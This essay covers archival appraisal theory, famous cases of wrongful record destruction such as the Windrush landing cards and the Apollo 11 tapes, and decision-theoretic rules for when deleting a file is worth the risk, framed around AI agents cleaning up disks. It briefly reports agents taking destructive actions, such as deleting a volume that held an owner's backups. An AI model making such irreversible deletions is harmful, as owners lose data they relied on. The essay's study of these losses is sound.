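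In *From the Top Down*, Bailey describes using the method on the branch that ran Canada's public pensions and family allowances. The branch had close to 50 million client files, and she and her colleagues had expected to keep a sample of them along with the computer data. When she traced the work from policy through payment to appeal, she found that the branch already produced detailed statistics, so the archive could do without most of the client data and took in far less than planned. She thinks that if the archive had looked at the client files in isolation, it would probably have kept an enormous and nearly worthless sample.

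Macroappraisal still requires a judgement of value, but at a higher level. Tschan repeats a question from another archivist, Terry Eastwood, who asked what an "important" office is important in relation to. An archivist who ranks a programme low at the start may also only glance at its files, and so miss evidence that would have changed the ranking. Bailey's hypothesis was partly wrong, and she could correct it because she then examined the branch's records.

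### The refused claims

An archivist following Jenkinson would ask only whether the benefits office still needs the files. It doesn't, so all 200,000 would be destroyed, including Ruth Lang's. But if the office had already transferred them to the archive, the archivist would have to keep them all.

Schellenberg would probably keep a sample. The files lost their primary value when the appeal period ended, and they add little evidential value because the office's policy files show how it worked. Their informational value is harder to judge. The files are bulky and published statistics cover the totals, but Schellenberg valued case files on sharecroppers and migrant workers for what they showed about a class of people, and refused claimants are such a class. If the archive took one file in a hundred at random, it would keep 2,000, and Lang's would have a 1 percent chance of being kept. Her three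 pages may well be unique, but they would matter most to her family, and Schellenberg told archivists to keep a sense of proportion about sentimental value.

How Booms ranked Lang's claim would depend a good deal on the newspapers of those years. It might rank high if welders' lung disease was a public controversy, but it would rank low if nobody wrote about people like her. He described a cruder practice in use at the German Federal Archives. For large sets of alphabetical case files, such as those of a health-benefits office, archivists there could keep the files of people whose surnames began with "La", for every fifth year. Ruth Lang's surname would qualify her file, which would then survive if it came from one of those years.

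An archivist using macroappraisal would favour the eligibility rules and the appeals, where claimants and officials argued in writing. Lang did not appeal, so the archivist would probably destroy her file. Yet Bailey notes that archivists using this method also look for gaps between how a programme was meant to work and how it did work. One such gap is that some people entitled to the benefit gave up after one refusal, so a second archivist could apply the same method and keep some files like hers.

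These answers differ because they concern a record's worth to different people: the office, future researchers, the public at the time, or anyone who wants to understand how the state treated its citizens. None of the four methods involves asking Lang or her relatives.

### Do archivists agree, and do they predict use?

These writers draw on experience, and most of it points to disagreement. None of them reports giving the same files to several archivists and comparing the results. After twenty years of working with advisory boards, Booms thought it virtually impossible to get any large number of historians to agree, because each favoured the records most useful for their own research. He also heard an archivist from Dresden say that within a year and a half of the fall of communism, many records she had once thought important no longer seemed so, while others she had thought unimportant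 now mattered.

In 1979 Canada's National Archives agreed to take every grant and award file from the Medical Research Council, and by 1995 these filled about 300 of the 332 metres of shelving that the council's records occupied. When Bailey reappraised the files, she concluded that the archive did not need most of them, because the grant committees' own files and the council's databases documented the work better. This case shows that a change of method can reverse the judgement of what to keep, but not how often two archivists using the same method would disagree.

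Schellenberg considered complete consistency in judging records both impossible and undesirable. If archives judge differently, one may keep what another discards. This protects against mistaken disposal, but only when several archives could hold the material and their archivists do not all think alike. A single AI model running on thousands of laptops would tend to make the same misjudgement on all of them.

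There is even less evidence on whether archivists correctly predict later use. The US National Archives held almost 19,000 cubic feet of papers on the transfer of public land to settlers, which it kept mainly as proof of who owned the land. Schellenberg reported that people used them extensively to trace their ancestors, but that scholars seldom used them to study the settlement of the West, although they could have. So archivists may be right to keep a record but wrong about how people will use it. Archives can count the boxes that no one opens and may later reappraise them, but they have no count of the destroyed files that readers would have requested. Rapport, who worked at the National Archives for 35 years, concluded that the best appraisal is the one that does the least harm.

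### What private owners keep

An agent tidying a laptop is handling someone's personal papers, and archival theory offers much less guidance on those. Pollard, in *The Appraisal of Personal Papers*, traces the neglect to the first manual of archival theory, written by three Dutch archivists in 1898, which defined archives as the documents of administrative bodies. Jenkinson considered memoirs useful supplements to archives, not archives themselves. Later writers on personal papers mostly told archivists to collect what researchers would use or what suited their institution's collecting policy. The effect shows in a survey of Australian collections that Pollard cites, which found a great many papers of politicians and writers and very few from many other groups.

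Even this literature is about whose papers an institution should want, not what an owner needs to know. Schellenberg treated sentimental value as a minor matter that archivists should keep in proportion, but for a family it may be the only value a thing has. His first test still applies, because an agent can often check whether the choir's laptop holds the only copy of a recording without knowing what the recording means to anyone. Booms's approach also works on a small scale, since concert programmes and messages from 2019 might show which performances the choir cared about at the time.

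Whittaker and Hirschberg (2001), in *The Character, Value, and Management of Personal Paper Archives*, studied record keeping from the owner's side, among staff at an industrial research laboratory who were about to move offices. The staff kept large archives that they valued highly. The researchers had expected them to discard a lot of paper, because the move gave them a reason to do so and much of the same material was available online. Only 49 percent of the documents were unique. The rest were copies of publicly available material or things their owners had not read.

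The study also found that people who filed their documents had more paper, and consulted it less often, than people who left theirs in piles. Whittaker and Hirschberg had expected the opposite, because filing makes a person consider each document. They suggest that filers put documents away before they could tell whether they would need them, and were then reluctant to discard what they had put effort into organising.

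People often make no decision about their digital belongings. *Rethinking Personal Digital Archiving* (Marshall, 2008) describes the usual approach as benign neglect. Files pile up on old computers and in online accounts because storage is cheap and going through them is tedious. Whether a file survives is therefore weak evidence of what its owner wanted.

So people do not seem to predict very well what they will need. In the errors these studies could observe, people had mostly kept things that turned out to be of little use, because researchers cannot count what is no longer in someone's office. In some cases nobody could have known. When the choir made its recordings in 2019, the solo was one of eleven. It became irreplaceable when the singer died the following year.

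### What survival shows

Owners' past behaviour may show what they will miss, even if they cannot say. Jenkinson relied on a version of this idea. He argued that a document in an archive had already passed one test, because someone had once decided to file it rather than throw it away.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) turned the idea into an algorithm in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*. People have usually been acting in a place for some time before a robot arrives, so the condition of the place partly reflects what they want. In the paper's main example, a person has been crossing a room with a fragile vase in the middle. If the person did not care about the vase, it would probably be broken by now. The robot finds it intact, infers that the person has been walking around it, and does the same. The robot can't learn whether the person minds walking on the carpet,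 because the room would look the same either way.

Write θ for a set of weights describing how much the person cares about each feature of the room, and s₀ for the state in which the robot finds it. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes s₀ most likely, where

P(s₀ | θ) = Σ P(start) × Π P(action | state, θ) × P(next state | state, action)

The sum runs over every history of a given length that could have ended in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of each history. The robot considers all the ways the room could have come to look as it does and finds the preferences that would have made that outcome most probable. This requires a model of how the room works, a rough model of how people choose their actions, and the length of time the person has been there.

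The same reasoning applies to the choir's recordings. Suppose that before looking at the folder's history an agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the conductor values it. The conductor has cleared out the disk ten times since 2019. Each time, the conductor would have deleted the folder with probability 0.3 if it was unwanted and 0.02 if it was valued. An unwanted folder survives ten clear-outs with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03, and a valued one with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82. Given that the folder is still there, the chance that the conductor values it is

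(0.1 × 0.82) / (0.1 × 0.82 + 0.9 × 0.03) ≈ 0.76

The estimate starts at 10 percent and can rise well above that. But if the conductor noticed the folder in only one of the ten clear-outs, it rises to only about 13 percent, and if nobody has cleared out the disk at all, it stays at 10. The calculation depends on how often somebody had both the opportunity and a reason to delete the folder, not on the folder's age.

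Shah and colleagues found this limit in their own tests. When they put the vase where the person would never have walked, its survival was no evidence of what the person wanted, and the robot broke it on the way to its goal. Relative reachability, the penalty for putting states out of reach, protected that vase because it does not depend on what anyone wants. A follow-up, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021), extended the method to simulated robots with more complicated movements, without needing a full description of how their world works. It still assumed that purposeful behaviour had produced the states it learned from, which is not true of a neglected hard disk.

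Clutter also makes signs of effort a less reliable guide to what an owner values. The filers Whittaker and Hirschberg studied had carefully named folders with neat subfolders, full of papers they rarely opened, and they kept them partly because of the work they had already put in. An agent that treated tidiness as a sign of present value would protect many files that their owner would not miss.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. An agent may conclude that a file is worthless because it survived through neglect, but neglect is no evidence either way. The ".env.old" file that Qu and colleagues described also looked forgotten, and it was vital. Archivists in several countries have proposed keeping all government records from before a certain date, whether or not anyone had chosen to preserve them. The dates Schellenberg lists include 1700 for Germany, 1750 for England and 1861 for Italy.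 The archivists reasoned that so much else from those centuries has disappeared that whatever remains is likely to be the only source.

An agent can sometimes find out whether someone chose to keep a record or it was kept automatically. If the conductor copied the recordings to the new laptop by hand and left other folders behind, the conductor chose to keep them. If a migration tool copied the whole disk overnight, the recordings' presence on the new laptop is not evidence of whether anyone wants them.

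## Records destroyed in error and what it cost

Occasionally somebody asks for a record that has been destroyed, the loss becomes public, and officials or historians work out who decided what. Among the best-documented cases, three concern government records and a fourth concerns old newspapers in public libraries.

### The Windrush landing cards

After the Second World War, people from the Caribbean moved to Britain as citizens of the United Kingdom and its colonies. They became known as the Windrush generation, after the ship that brought several hundred of them in 1948. The Immigration Act 1971 confirmed that those already settled in Britain could stay. But *Windrush Lessons Learned Review* (Williams, 2020), an inquiry commissioned by the Home Office, found that the government gave them no documents to prove this and kept no record of who they were.

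The Home Office, which runs immigration control, kept paper slips in a basement near one of its offices that recorded people's names, arrival dates and sometimes the name of the ship. When staff could find no other trace of a person's arrival, a senior officer would look through the slips, according to Gulf Times' *Home Office destroyed Windrush landing cards*.

In June 2009 the UK Border Agency, then part of the Home Office, approved a business case for disposing of millions of paper records, including the Windrush landing cards. It destroyed the cards in October 2010, according to Channel 4's *Who destroyed the Windrush landing cards*. Alan Johnson, the Home Secretary in 2009, called it an administrative decision by the agency. Channel 4 found no evidence on whether Theresa May, the Home Secretary in 2010, knew about it.

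The Home Office later said that the Data Protection Act 1998 forbade keeping personal information for longer than necessary, and that the agency had judged the slips to be "of limited value". The legal reason is weak. Boyd, Woollard and colleagues (2018) point out in *The destruction of the ‘Windrush’ disembarkation cards* that the Act had an exemption for research, and that a code of practice endorsed by the regulator had warned against destroying files out of excessive caution. Lomas (2018) adds in a *Report on* their letter that the agency appears to have weighed the cost of storage.

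A former employee told The Guardian, in an article reposted by the Society of American Archivists, that staff had objected, warning that it would become harder to check the histories of older Caribbean-born residents. The department did not have to consult anyone outside. Lomas notes that it decided both whether it still needed the slips and whether they deserved permanent preservation. Nokes (2018), the minister responsible, said in a written answer, *Immigration*, that the department also did not have to assess the effect on ethnic minorities, because equality law made an exception for immigration.

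From 2012 the government tried to make life difficult for illegal immigrants, and new laws required landlords, banks and others to check people's immigration status. Many of the Windrush generation had never needed a passport and now had to prove that they were in Britain lawfully. Williams found that officials sometimes demanded evidence for every year of residence, often more than 40 years. With the slips gone, some applicants received a standard letter with the words "no trace of you in our files", according to The Independent. Williams counted 164 people whom the government had detained, removed from the country or both. Others lost their jobs or homes.

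The Home Office and two barristers differed on how much the slips would have helped. The Home Office argued that a record of arrival does not show whether a person stayed. Damian Krushner, an immigration barrister, told Channel 4 that a slip would not usually have been enough on its own but could have supported other evidence. He thought the number of people whose status it would have changed was "very low – but not zero". Another barrister, Adrian Berry, considered the slips more important because they were often the first official trace of a person in Britain.

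It is also unclear how many of the Windrush generation had a landing card. According to Nokes, most Commonwealth citizens did not have to complete one until the 1971 Act took effect, after the Windrush generation had arrived. Boyd and colleagues describe the destroyed set as a record of about half a million migrants, but they cite a study of Caribbean migration, not an inventory of the destroyed records. Goldsmiths' *Online Windrush records preserve history* (2019) explains that the manifest for the Windrush itself survives at the UK National Archives. Similar lists survive for other ships, but Lomas says they cover only 1947 to 1953. They would not help Joycelyn, whom Williams interviewed, because she arrived as a child in 1963.

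The scandal would have happened even if the slips had survived. Nathaniel, another of Williams's cases, went on holiday to Jamaica in 2001 and was unable to return, nine years before the agency destroyed anything. Williams traces the causes to immigration laws from the 1960s onwards and to a department that had forgotten whom those laws protected. In 2006 officials still had an internal instruction to accept reasonably persuasive evidence, such as having married and raised a family in Britain before 1973, so a slip would seldom have decided a case. A union leader told MPs in the Home Affairs Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018) that officials lost this kind of discretion in about 2011 or 2012. After destroying the slips, the department began to demand more proof, which made the lost slips more valuable as evidence.

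The Home Office's compensation scheme had paid more than £100 million by early 2025, and it remains open. In November 2026 the department offered £600,000 in grants to groups that help claimants, according to EconoTimes' *U.K. Offers £600,000 for Windrush Claim Advocacy in 2027-28*. The payments cover harm from the whole scandal. Nobody has worked out how much of that harm the slips would have prevented, so the total does not measure the harm caused by destroying them.

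Boyd and colleagues argue that researchers also lost the chance to use the slips to trace how a whole group of migrants fared into old age. Their examples of old records that proved useful in this way include a survey of what British families ate between 1937 and 1939, which researchers later used to link childhood diet to cancer. Some of the records behind such studies survived only by accident.

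### The Apollo 11 tapes

The television camera that Apollo 11 took to the Moon in July 1969 sent ten pictures a second, each of 320 lines, a format no television station could broadcast. Three tracking stations, one in California and two in Australia, converted the signal for live television. The conversion and the long relay to Houston made the picture much worse, but engineers at the tracking stations could watch the sharp original on special monitors. They also recorded it on one-inch magnetic tape in case the live relay failed. According to NASA's *The Apollo 11 Telemetry Data Recordings*, the tapes went to NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, where staff reviewed them for some months, decided that the Apollo programme no longer needed the data, and sent the tapes to a federal records store.

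In 1997 a British author rang the Parkes observatory in Australia to ask about its part in the mission. John Sarkissian, a scientist there, began looking into it, and in 2001 he found a Polaroid photograph of one of the monitors, which was far clearer than anything the public had seen. Retired engineers and enthusiasts, and later an official team, spent thousands of hours looking for the tapes.

Goddard's records staff found forms in its filing cabinets that described the contents of many boxes only as "magnetic tapes". The set of Apollo tapes had once filled 2,614 containers at the federal records store, which still listed two. The searchers found a single damaged box there, at the back of a bottom shelf, with nine tapes from Apollo 9. Staff had withdrawn the rest, often signing only as "NASA Goddard".

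Richard Nafzger, who led the search, found a likely reason in Goddard's weekly reports from 1981. Manufacturers had changed the way they made magnetic tape, and much of the new tape became unusable within a few years. Meanwhile, the Landsat satellites, which photograph the Earth, needed 60 more reels a day. Goddard took 25,443 boxes of tape out of storage that year. Nafzger concluded that staff had erased and reused about 45 moonwalk tapes.

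Nobody has found a record of the erasure. The store's records show that most of the Apollo containers left in the 1970s, which fits only loosely with a shortage that came some years later. NASA has not ruled out that Goddard threw some tapes away because storage was expensive. A former division chief recalled that his staff removed the labels from old tapes and erased them, but only with approval from the Johnson Space Center in Houston, which controlled the Apollo data. Neither he nor anyone else could remember who would have given that approval.

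The moonwalk survives in other recordings. The searchers found the CBS network's broadcast tapes, films in Houston that nobody had watched for 36 years, a copy of a tape made in Sydney, and a technician's amateur film of one of the sharp monitors. A restoration company cleaned up the best of these, and NASA released 15 scenes for the fortieth anniversary in 2009. NASA puts no price on the lasting loss, which is the difference between a restored broadcast and the original picture.

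Nafzger doubted that the tapes would have passed an appraisal at the time, since they were backups and nobody could yet do anything more with them. He may be right that they would not have seemed important, because digital restoration was decades away. But engineers already knew that the conversion would spoil the picture, so they could have told an archivist that no other recording was as good. So Schellenberg's test of uniqueness would have been much easier to apply than his test of importance.

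Even if the tapes had been kept, they would have been useless without a machine to play them. By 2004 the last such machine was in a Goddard laboratory due to close within months. The searchers warned in CSIRO's *The Apollo11 SSTV Tapes Search* that without that machine nobody could ever play any of the Apollo data tapes.

### The 1890 census

The 1890 United States census recorded nearly 63 million people, with a separate sheet for each family. In January 1921 a fire broke out in the basement of the Commerce Department building in Washington, where the sheets were stacked outside the fireproof vault. According to *First in the Path of the Firemen* (1996), by Kellee Blake of the National Archives, the director of the census estimated that a quarter of the sheets had burned and that fire, smoke or water had damaged half of the rest. On those figures, about three-eighths escaped damage.

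More than a decade after the fire, the government destroyed most of what was left, though people often blame the fire for the whole loss. In 1921, historians, lawyers and genealogists had heard rumours that the Census Bureau would throw the remains away and had written to protest. A new director assured them that he had no such plan.

In December 1932 the Census Bureau's chief clerk sent the Librarian of Congress a list of papers the bureau no longer needed for its own business and asked him to name any worth keeping for their historical interest. This was the normal procedure before the National Archives existed. Item 22 was the original population sheets from 1890. The Librarian named nothing on the list, and Congress authorised the destruction on 21 February 1933, the day after President Hoover laid the cornerstone of the National Archives building. Accounts differ on whether officials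 destroyed the sheets in 1934 or 1935.

This procedure treated the lack of an objection as consent. The result would have been the same whether the Librarian had decided that item 22 was not worth keeping or had never read that far down the list. The people who had protested in 1921 would have objected again, but the procedure did not require anyone to tell them.

Fragments survive that name a little over 6,000 people, or about one in 10,000 of those counted. The published statistics also survive, so the lost information is mainly about individuals and households. Anyone tracing an American family through the census has to jump from 1880 to 1900, across two decades of heavy immigration. Nobody has estimated the monetary cost of this loss either.

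### Newspapers after microfilming

Starting in the mid-twentieth century, the Library of Congress and many other American libraries microfilmed their old newspapers, then sold or discarded the bound volumes. They believed that wood-pulp newsprint would soon crumble and that film would preserve the contents in much less space.

The novelist Nicholson Baker attacked this policy in *Double Fold* (2001). The title refers to a test in which a librarian folds the corner of a page back and forth until it breaks. Paper that broke after a few folds counted as brittle, but Baker pointed out that readers turn pages rather than fold them, and that many volumes that failed the test were still readable. He also found microfilm with missing issues, cropped pages and text too blurred to read. Black-and-white film lost the colour of the illustrated Sunday supplements that papers such as Joseph Pulitzer's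 *New York World* printed around 1900. When the British Library disposed of its American newspapers in 1999, Baker bought many of the volumes and later gave them to Duke University.

Librarians replied that Baker had ignored their circumstances. Richard Cox, who taught archival studies at the University of Pittsburgh, wrote a book in response, *Vandals in the Stacks?* (2002), arguing that libraries cannot keep everything and have to choose which originals to preserve. Other librarians pointed out that some newsprint really was falling apart, and that film let people read papers in places that had never held the originals.

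Baker and the librarians both had good reasons for their positions, but they were partly answering different questions. The librarians did not want to keep the same newspaper in 50 buildings, and Baker wanted at least one complete set to survive somewhere. Each library could reasonably discard its own set if another library kept one, but when many libraries relied on the same film, nobody was responsible for keeping the last original. A task force of scholars and librarians accepted part of Baker's case in *The Evidence in Hand* (2001), which recommended shared stores for original printed material.

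No one knows how many of the discarded volumes were the last good copies. Baker wanted libraries that receive public money to publish lists of what they discard. Such lists would at least have let others object or offer to take the volumes.

### Four kinds of error

The Border Agency, Goddard and the Census Bureau each judged records by whether they still needed them. Jenkinson recommended this test, and by his standard the disposals were mostly proper. Goddard was right that the Apollo programme had finished with the tapes, and the Census Bureau had long since published its tables. Their error was to treat their own needs as everyone's. The Border Agency's mistake was worse, because its own staff still used the slips and had told their managers so.

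Both the newspapers and the Apollo tapes were lost because people assumed that a copy was adequate without comparing it with the original. Whether a copy is adequate depends on what it is used for. Microfilm will usually do for checking the date of an election, but not for studying colour printing. People also assume that there is a good copy elsewhere. A retired tracking-station worker in Canberra kept a tape in his garage for 36 years, believing that it showed the moonwalk. A former colleague told NASA that nobody had thought much of it, because the originals were supposedly safe in America. The originals were gone, and the tape turned out to contain test data from 1967. An agent that deletes the larger of two matching photographs likewise assumes, without checking, that the smaller one is adequate. This error is the easiest to prevent, because the original is still there to compare with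 the copy.

In the census case, officials took silence as agreement. Someone who says nothing may agree, may not have understood the question or may never have received it, and the Census Bureau had no way to tell which. It had also asked only the Librarian, who stood in for everyone else with an interest in the records. In the Border Agency case, people did object, and the agency went ahead anyway. What an agent should do when an owner does not reply is a separate problem.

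Finally, an urgent shortage can outweigh a remote and uncertain use. Goddard needed tape, libraries needed shelf space, and the Border Agency was paying for storage. The burden of keeping something usually falls on a particular manager this year, while the benefit may go to a stranger decades later. An agent working on a full disk is in a similar position, because it can see how much space it needs but not who might want the files.

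Destroying records to relieve a shortage is sometimes justified. The Landsat images had value too, and they needed tape. But Landsat's extra demand came to 60 reels a day, so reusing the 45 moonwalk tapes would have met less than one day of it. The tapes were hard to spare because their labels and forms did not distinguish them from thousands of others. An agent short of disk space can open the files to see what they are, but Goddard's staff could not easily do that with a warehouse of tape. How to weigh a small chance of a large loss against a certain small saving is a question for decision theory.

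### The selection problem

People remember harmful destruction but not harmless disposals, so these cases are weak evidence that archives and offices should destroy much less. The Border Agency approved the disposal of millions of paper records in 2009, and the landing slips are the only ones that most people have heard of. Goddard withdrew 42,996 boxes of magnetic tape between 1981 and 1983. If each box held about five tapes, as the Apollo boxes did, that is roughly 215,000 tapes, of which the public has missed 45.

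Those numbers do not show that the other disposals were harmless, because harmful ones can go unreported too. The Conversation's *Windrush scandal* observes that people tend to notice the importance of archives only when archives stop working. NASA accepts that the search might never have begun if the British author had not phoned Parkes. The landing slips became news because a former employee spoke to a journalist while the people affected were still alive and in trouble.

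The difficulty can be put as a short equation. Suppose that an institution makes N disposals, that a share r of them do harm, and that each harmful one has a chance d of becoming publicly known. The number of known cases will then be about

K = N × r × d

Known cases can show how people come to destroy the wrong records, but not how often they do it, because the share of harmful disposals that become known is uncertain. Suppose four cases are known out of ten million disposals. If half of all harmful disposals become known, fewer than one disposal in a million did harm. If only one harmful disposal in 100,000 becomes known, 4 percent did. Finding a fifth case would hardly narrow this range.

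Whether anyone notices a loss also depends on what was destroyed. Millions of people care about the Moon landing, and genealogists look for the 1890 census every day. If the benefits office destroyed Ruth Lang's three handwritten pages, perhaps two or three relatives would care, and they might not know the pages had existed. The famous cases are therefore weak evidence about small private losses, which are the kind an agent on a laptop is most likely to cause.

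Known cases of over-retention are biased in a similar way. Most files kept unnecessarily harm nobody, and the few that become known do so through a leak. After attackers stole the details of millions of people from Equifax, a credit agency, the British regulator fined it £500,000 in 2018 and noted that it had kept personal data for longer than it needed. Lomas expected other organisations to react by destroying personal data much sooner. Organisations may destroy too much after reading about Equifax or keep too much after reading about Windrush, although neither case shows how common the mistake is.

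An institution could estimate how often it destroys records in error by setting aside a random sample of what it was about to destroy, say one box in a hundred, and recording how often anyone asked for something in it. That would take decades for government files, but a company that runs AI agents could do it in months by holding every deleted file for 90 days and counting how many the owners asked to have back. The count would be too low, because some owners never notice that a file has gone and others don't need it until after the 90 days.

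## When the loss from deleting outweighs the cost of keeping

Goddard gained less than a day's supply of tape by erasing the moonwalk tapes, and the chance that anyone would want them may have looked small at the time. In decision theory, the way to compare a certain small gain with an unlikely large loss is to multiply each possible result by its probability and add the products. For a single item, let B be the value of deleting it, in freed space, less clutter and a lower risk of a leak. Let L be the loss from deleting the item if somebody turns out to value it, and let p be the probability that somebody does. B and L can be in any unit, such as pounds or hours, as long as it is the same for both.

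Deleting always brings in B, and it costs L with probability p. Compared with keeping the thing for good, the average gain is therefore

B − pL

This is positive when p is below B/L, which is the threshold probability.

For the choir's folder of recordings, say that B is 20, L is 100 and p is 0.1. If the agent deletes the folder, the choir gains 20 if nobody wants the recordings. If somebody does, the choir ends up 80 worse off, because it loses 100 but still gets the disk space. The average is 0.9 × 20 − 0.1 × 80 = 10, so deletion is the better choice on these numbers. The threshold for p is 20/100, or 0.2, which means the agent needs to be at least 80 percent sure that nobody wants the folder. If L were 1,000, it would need to be 98 percent sure.

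New evidence changes the decision only if it moves p across the threshold. If the folder had survived ten clear-outs by the conductor, p would rise from 0.1 to about 0.76, and deletion would lose 56 on average. If the conductor had noticed the folder in only one of them, p would be about 0.13, and deletion would still gain 7 on average.

L is the loss that remains after any recovery. If the conductor has a spare set at home and copying it back costs 5, then L is 5, and deleting the laptop's set makes sense even if the choir certainly wants the recordings. This holds only if the spare set exists. Crane thought he had recent backups, but Railway had stored them in the volume that the agent deleted.

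The rule compares deleting now with keeping for good, and leaves out the option of keeping the folder for a while to learn more.

### What the average hides

An agent that is 99 percent sure that each of 1,000 files is rubbish will delete about ten that somebody wants, if its confidence is accurate. The chance that it deletes no wanted files is about 1 in 23,000. The threshold rule allows for this as long as B is the benefit of deleting one file rather than of clearing the whole folder. If clearing all 1,000 files is worth 20, deleting each one is worth 0.02. With L at 100, the threshold for each file is 0.0002, so the agent would have to be 99.98 percent sure that each one is rubbish. If it deleted them all at 99 percent, it would gain 20 and lose about 1,000.

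The average loss also doesn't show how unevenly value is spread. A folder with a 1-in-10 chance of a loss of 100 and a folder with a 1-in-1,000 chance of a loss of 10,000 have the same average loss. Someone who deletes folders of the second type will probably do it hundreds of times without a complaint, and may conclude that it is safe. In lawsuits, the concentration can be extreme. In large American cases that went to trial in 2008, the parties handed over about 5 million pages on average and marked only about 5,000 of them as exhibits, according to a study cited in KMWorld's *The High Cost of the Litigation Process*. Checking a sample gives little protection. If one file in 1,000 holds nearly all the value, an agent that opens 50 at random has a 95 percent chance of missing it.

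An agent can also be wrong about many folders at once. Take 1,000 folders like the choir's, each with a 10 percent chance of being wanted. If those chances are independent, about 100 folders will be wanted, and deleting all 1,000 will almost always gain the owners between 7,000 and 13,000. Suppose instead that the agent deletes them all because of one assumption, such as that anything untouched since 2019 is abandoned, and that there is a 10 percent chance the assumption is wrong and all 1,000 folders are wanted. The average gain is still 10,000, but the owners now have a 90 percent chance of gaining 20,000 and a 10 percent chance of losing 80,000.

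The company that runs Madison Square Garden, a New York arena, found such a shared fault in 2024. It had set its email software to preserve certain employees' messages for a lawsuit, but the messages were missing. Michael Berman, who writes about electronic evidence, reports that a forensic expert the company hired traced the loss to a fault that had affected other cases too.

When items can stand in for one another, it matters whether mistakes share a cause, even to an owner who cares only about the average loss. If the choir has ten recordings of the same concert, losing any nine does little harm, but losing the tenth as well does a great deal. One bad assumption can destroy all ten, which independent mistakes will hardly ever do. The libraries that discarded their newspapers had this problem because they all relied on the same microfilm.

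### Keeping as signal detection

The agent has to estimate p from signs such as a file's name, contents and history, which can be misleading in either direction. In *Finders, keepers?*, William Jones (2004) used signal detection, a theory from 1954 about telling a meaningful signal from noise, to analyse how people decide what to keep. He illustrates it with the boy who cried wolf, who hears a twig snap and has to decide at once whether to call for help. If there is a wolf and he does nothing, the error is called a miss. If he calls and there is no wolf, it is a false positive, and the townspeople are less likely to come next time.

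For a document, a miss is failing to keep something useful, and a false positive is keeping something useless. These are close to wrongful destruction and over-retention, but not identical, because Jones calls information useless if nobody ever uses it, and the singer's family might treasure a recording they can't bear to play.

Jones writes the value of each choice as

E(keep) = V(hit) × p + V(false positive) × (1 − p)

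E(not keep) = V(miss) × p + V(correct rejection) × (1 − p)

where V is the value of an outcome, a hit is keeping something useful, and a correct rejection is discarding something useless. In the choir's case, keeping the folder costs 20 whether or not anybody wants it, a miss costs 100 and a correct rejection costs nothing. Keeping therefore comes to −20 and deleting to −10. The difference is 10, as before.

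The theory adds a cut-off, which the owner can move, for how useful a file must look to be worth keeping. The owner has to choose where to set it because some useless files look more useful than some useful ones. Jones expects lawyers and doctors to set a low cut-off at work, because missing records do them so much harm. The table shows the effect for 1,000 invented folders, of which 100 are wanted. Keeping a folder costs 20.

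| Policy | Wanted folders kept | Unwanted folders kept | Total cost if L is 100 | Total cost if L is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete everything | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Keep what looks clearly useful | 70 | 100 | 6,400 | 33,400 |
| Keep what might be useful | 95 | 400 | 10,400 | 14,900 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | 20,000 | 20,000 |

When L is 100, the stricter policy is cheapest, even though it destroys 30 folders that somebody wanted. When L is 1,000, the more generous policy is cheapest, although four-fifths of what it keeps is unwanted. Keeping everything is never the cheapest of the four policies here.

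Moving the cut-off reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To make fewer of both, the owner has to get better at judging which files are worth keeping, and Jones suggests that spending more time on each item would help. He thinks the judgement depends on what the item contains, what its owner will need, and what the owner already has. An agent can check the item's contents and much of what the owner already has, but it knows far less about what the owner will need.

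Jones also explains that useless files take up disk space, distract people, and make useful files harder to find. People tend to overlook the last two problems when sorting their own things. He describes the "old magazine effect", in which someone sets out to throw away a pile of magazines, sees an interesting cover, and keeps an issue that will lie unread for another three years. An agent trying to free space on a full disk is more likely to make the opposite mistake and delete something worth keeping.

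Moving a file instead of deleting it can combine the two errors. Jones points out that a misfiled document clutters the folder it is in and is missing from the one where its owner will look. If an agent moves the recordings into a folder called "misc_old", it has kept them, but the conductor may never find them. Jones's paper makes an argument without measuring anything, and it doesn't put a price on either kind of mistake, though courts and regulators sometimes do.

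### What courts charge for lost evidence

In an American civil lawsuit, each side must give relevant documents to the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Anyone who expects a lawsuit must therefore preserve possible evidence. The Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015) explains that this duty comes from earlier court decisions. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, in its present form since December 2015, governs what a federal court may do when someone loses electronic evidence.

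In Counsel Stack's text of *Fed. R. Civ. P. 37*, the rule applies only if a party lost information it should have preserved, because it failed to take reasonable steps to keep it, and further discovery cannot replace it. If the loss has harmed the other side's case, the court may order only what is needed to cure that harm. The court may impose the harshest measures only if it finds that the party intended to deprive the other side of the evidence. It may then tell the jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable, or end the case in the other side's favour. Before 2015, courts in several parts of the country could tell a jury to draw that conclusion even when the loss was negligent, according to the *Judicature* article *Rule 37(e)* (2015). They can still do so for physical evidence.

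Charles Oakley, a former basketball player, sued the Madison Square Garden company, saying that its security guards had assaulted him while removing him from a game in February 2017. By September 2017 at the latest, he had a duty to preserve his text messages about the incident. He replaced his phone without backing it up and lost every message from before February 2022. According to Berman, an expert told the court that copying the phone's contents would have cost about $500.

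Oakley testified that he did not text a lot and got about six or seven texts a day. His carrier's records showed that he had sent at least 826 in the three weeks after the game. The content was gone, and asking the people he had written to did not replace it. The judge found that the company could no longer use those messages to argue, for instance, that a man who had just been assaulted would have mentioned it to someone. He also found that Oakley had acted with intent, so he decided to let the jury hold the loss against Oakley.

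Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Knick Oakley Must Pay $642,000 Over Deleted Text Messages* (2025) reports that Oakley must also pay about $642,000 of the other side's legal fees and costs. In August 2026 the judge upheld that award and dismissed Oakley's remaining claims, according to Dechert (2026), the company's law firm. The ruling was based on videos and eyewitnesses rather than the missing texts, and Oakley's lawyers hope an appeal court will overturn it, according to Front Office Sports' *MSG Gets Major Win in Ninth Year of Charles Oakley Legal Battle* (2026).

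A $500 copy was worth making if the chance of a $642,000 bill was more than about 1 in 1,300. The judge awarded the fees under the part of the rule that does not require bad intent, so someone who was only careless could face a similar demand. But the amount mostly reflects how long two sets of lawyers argued, and newspapers report the large awards, so this one may not be typical.

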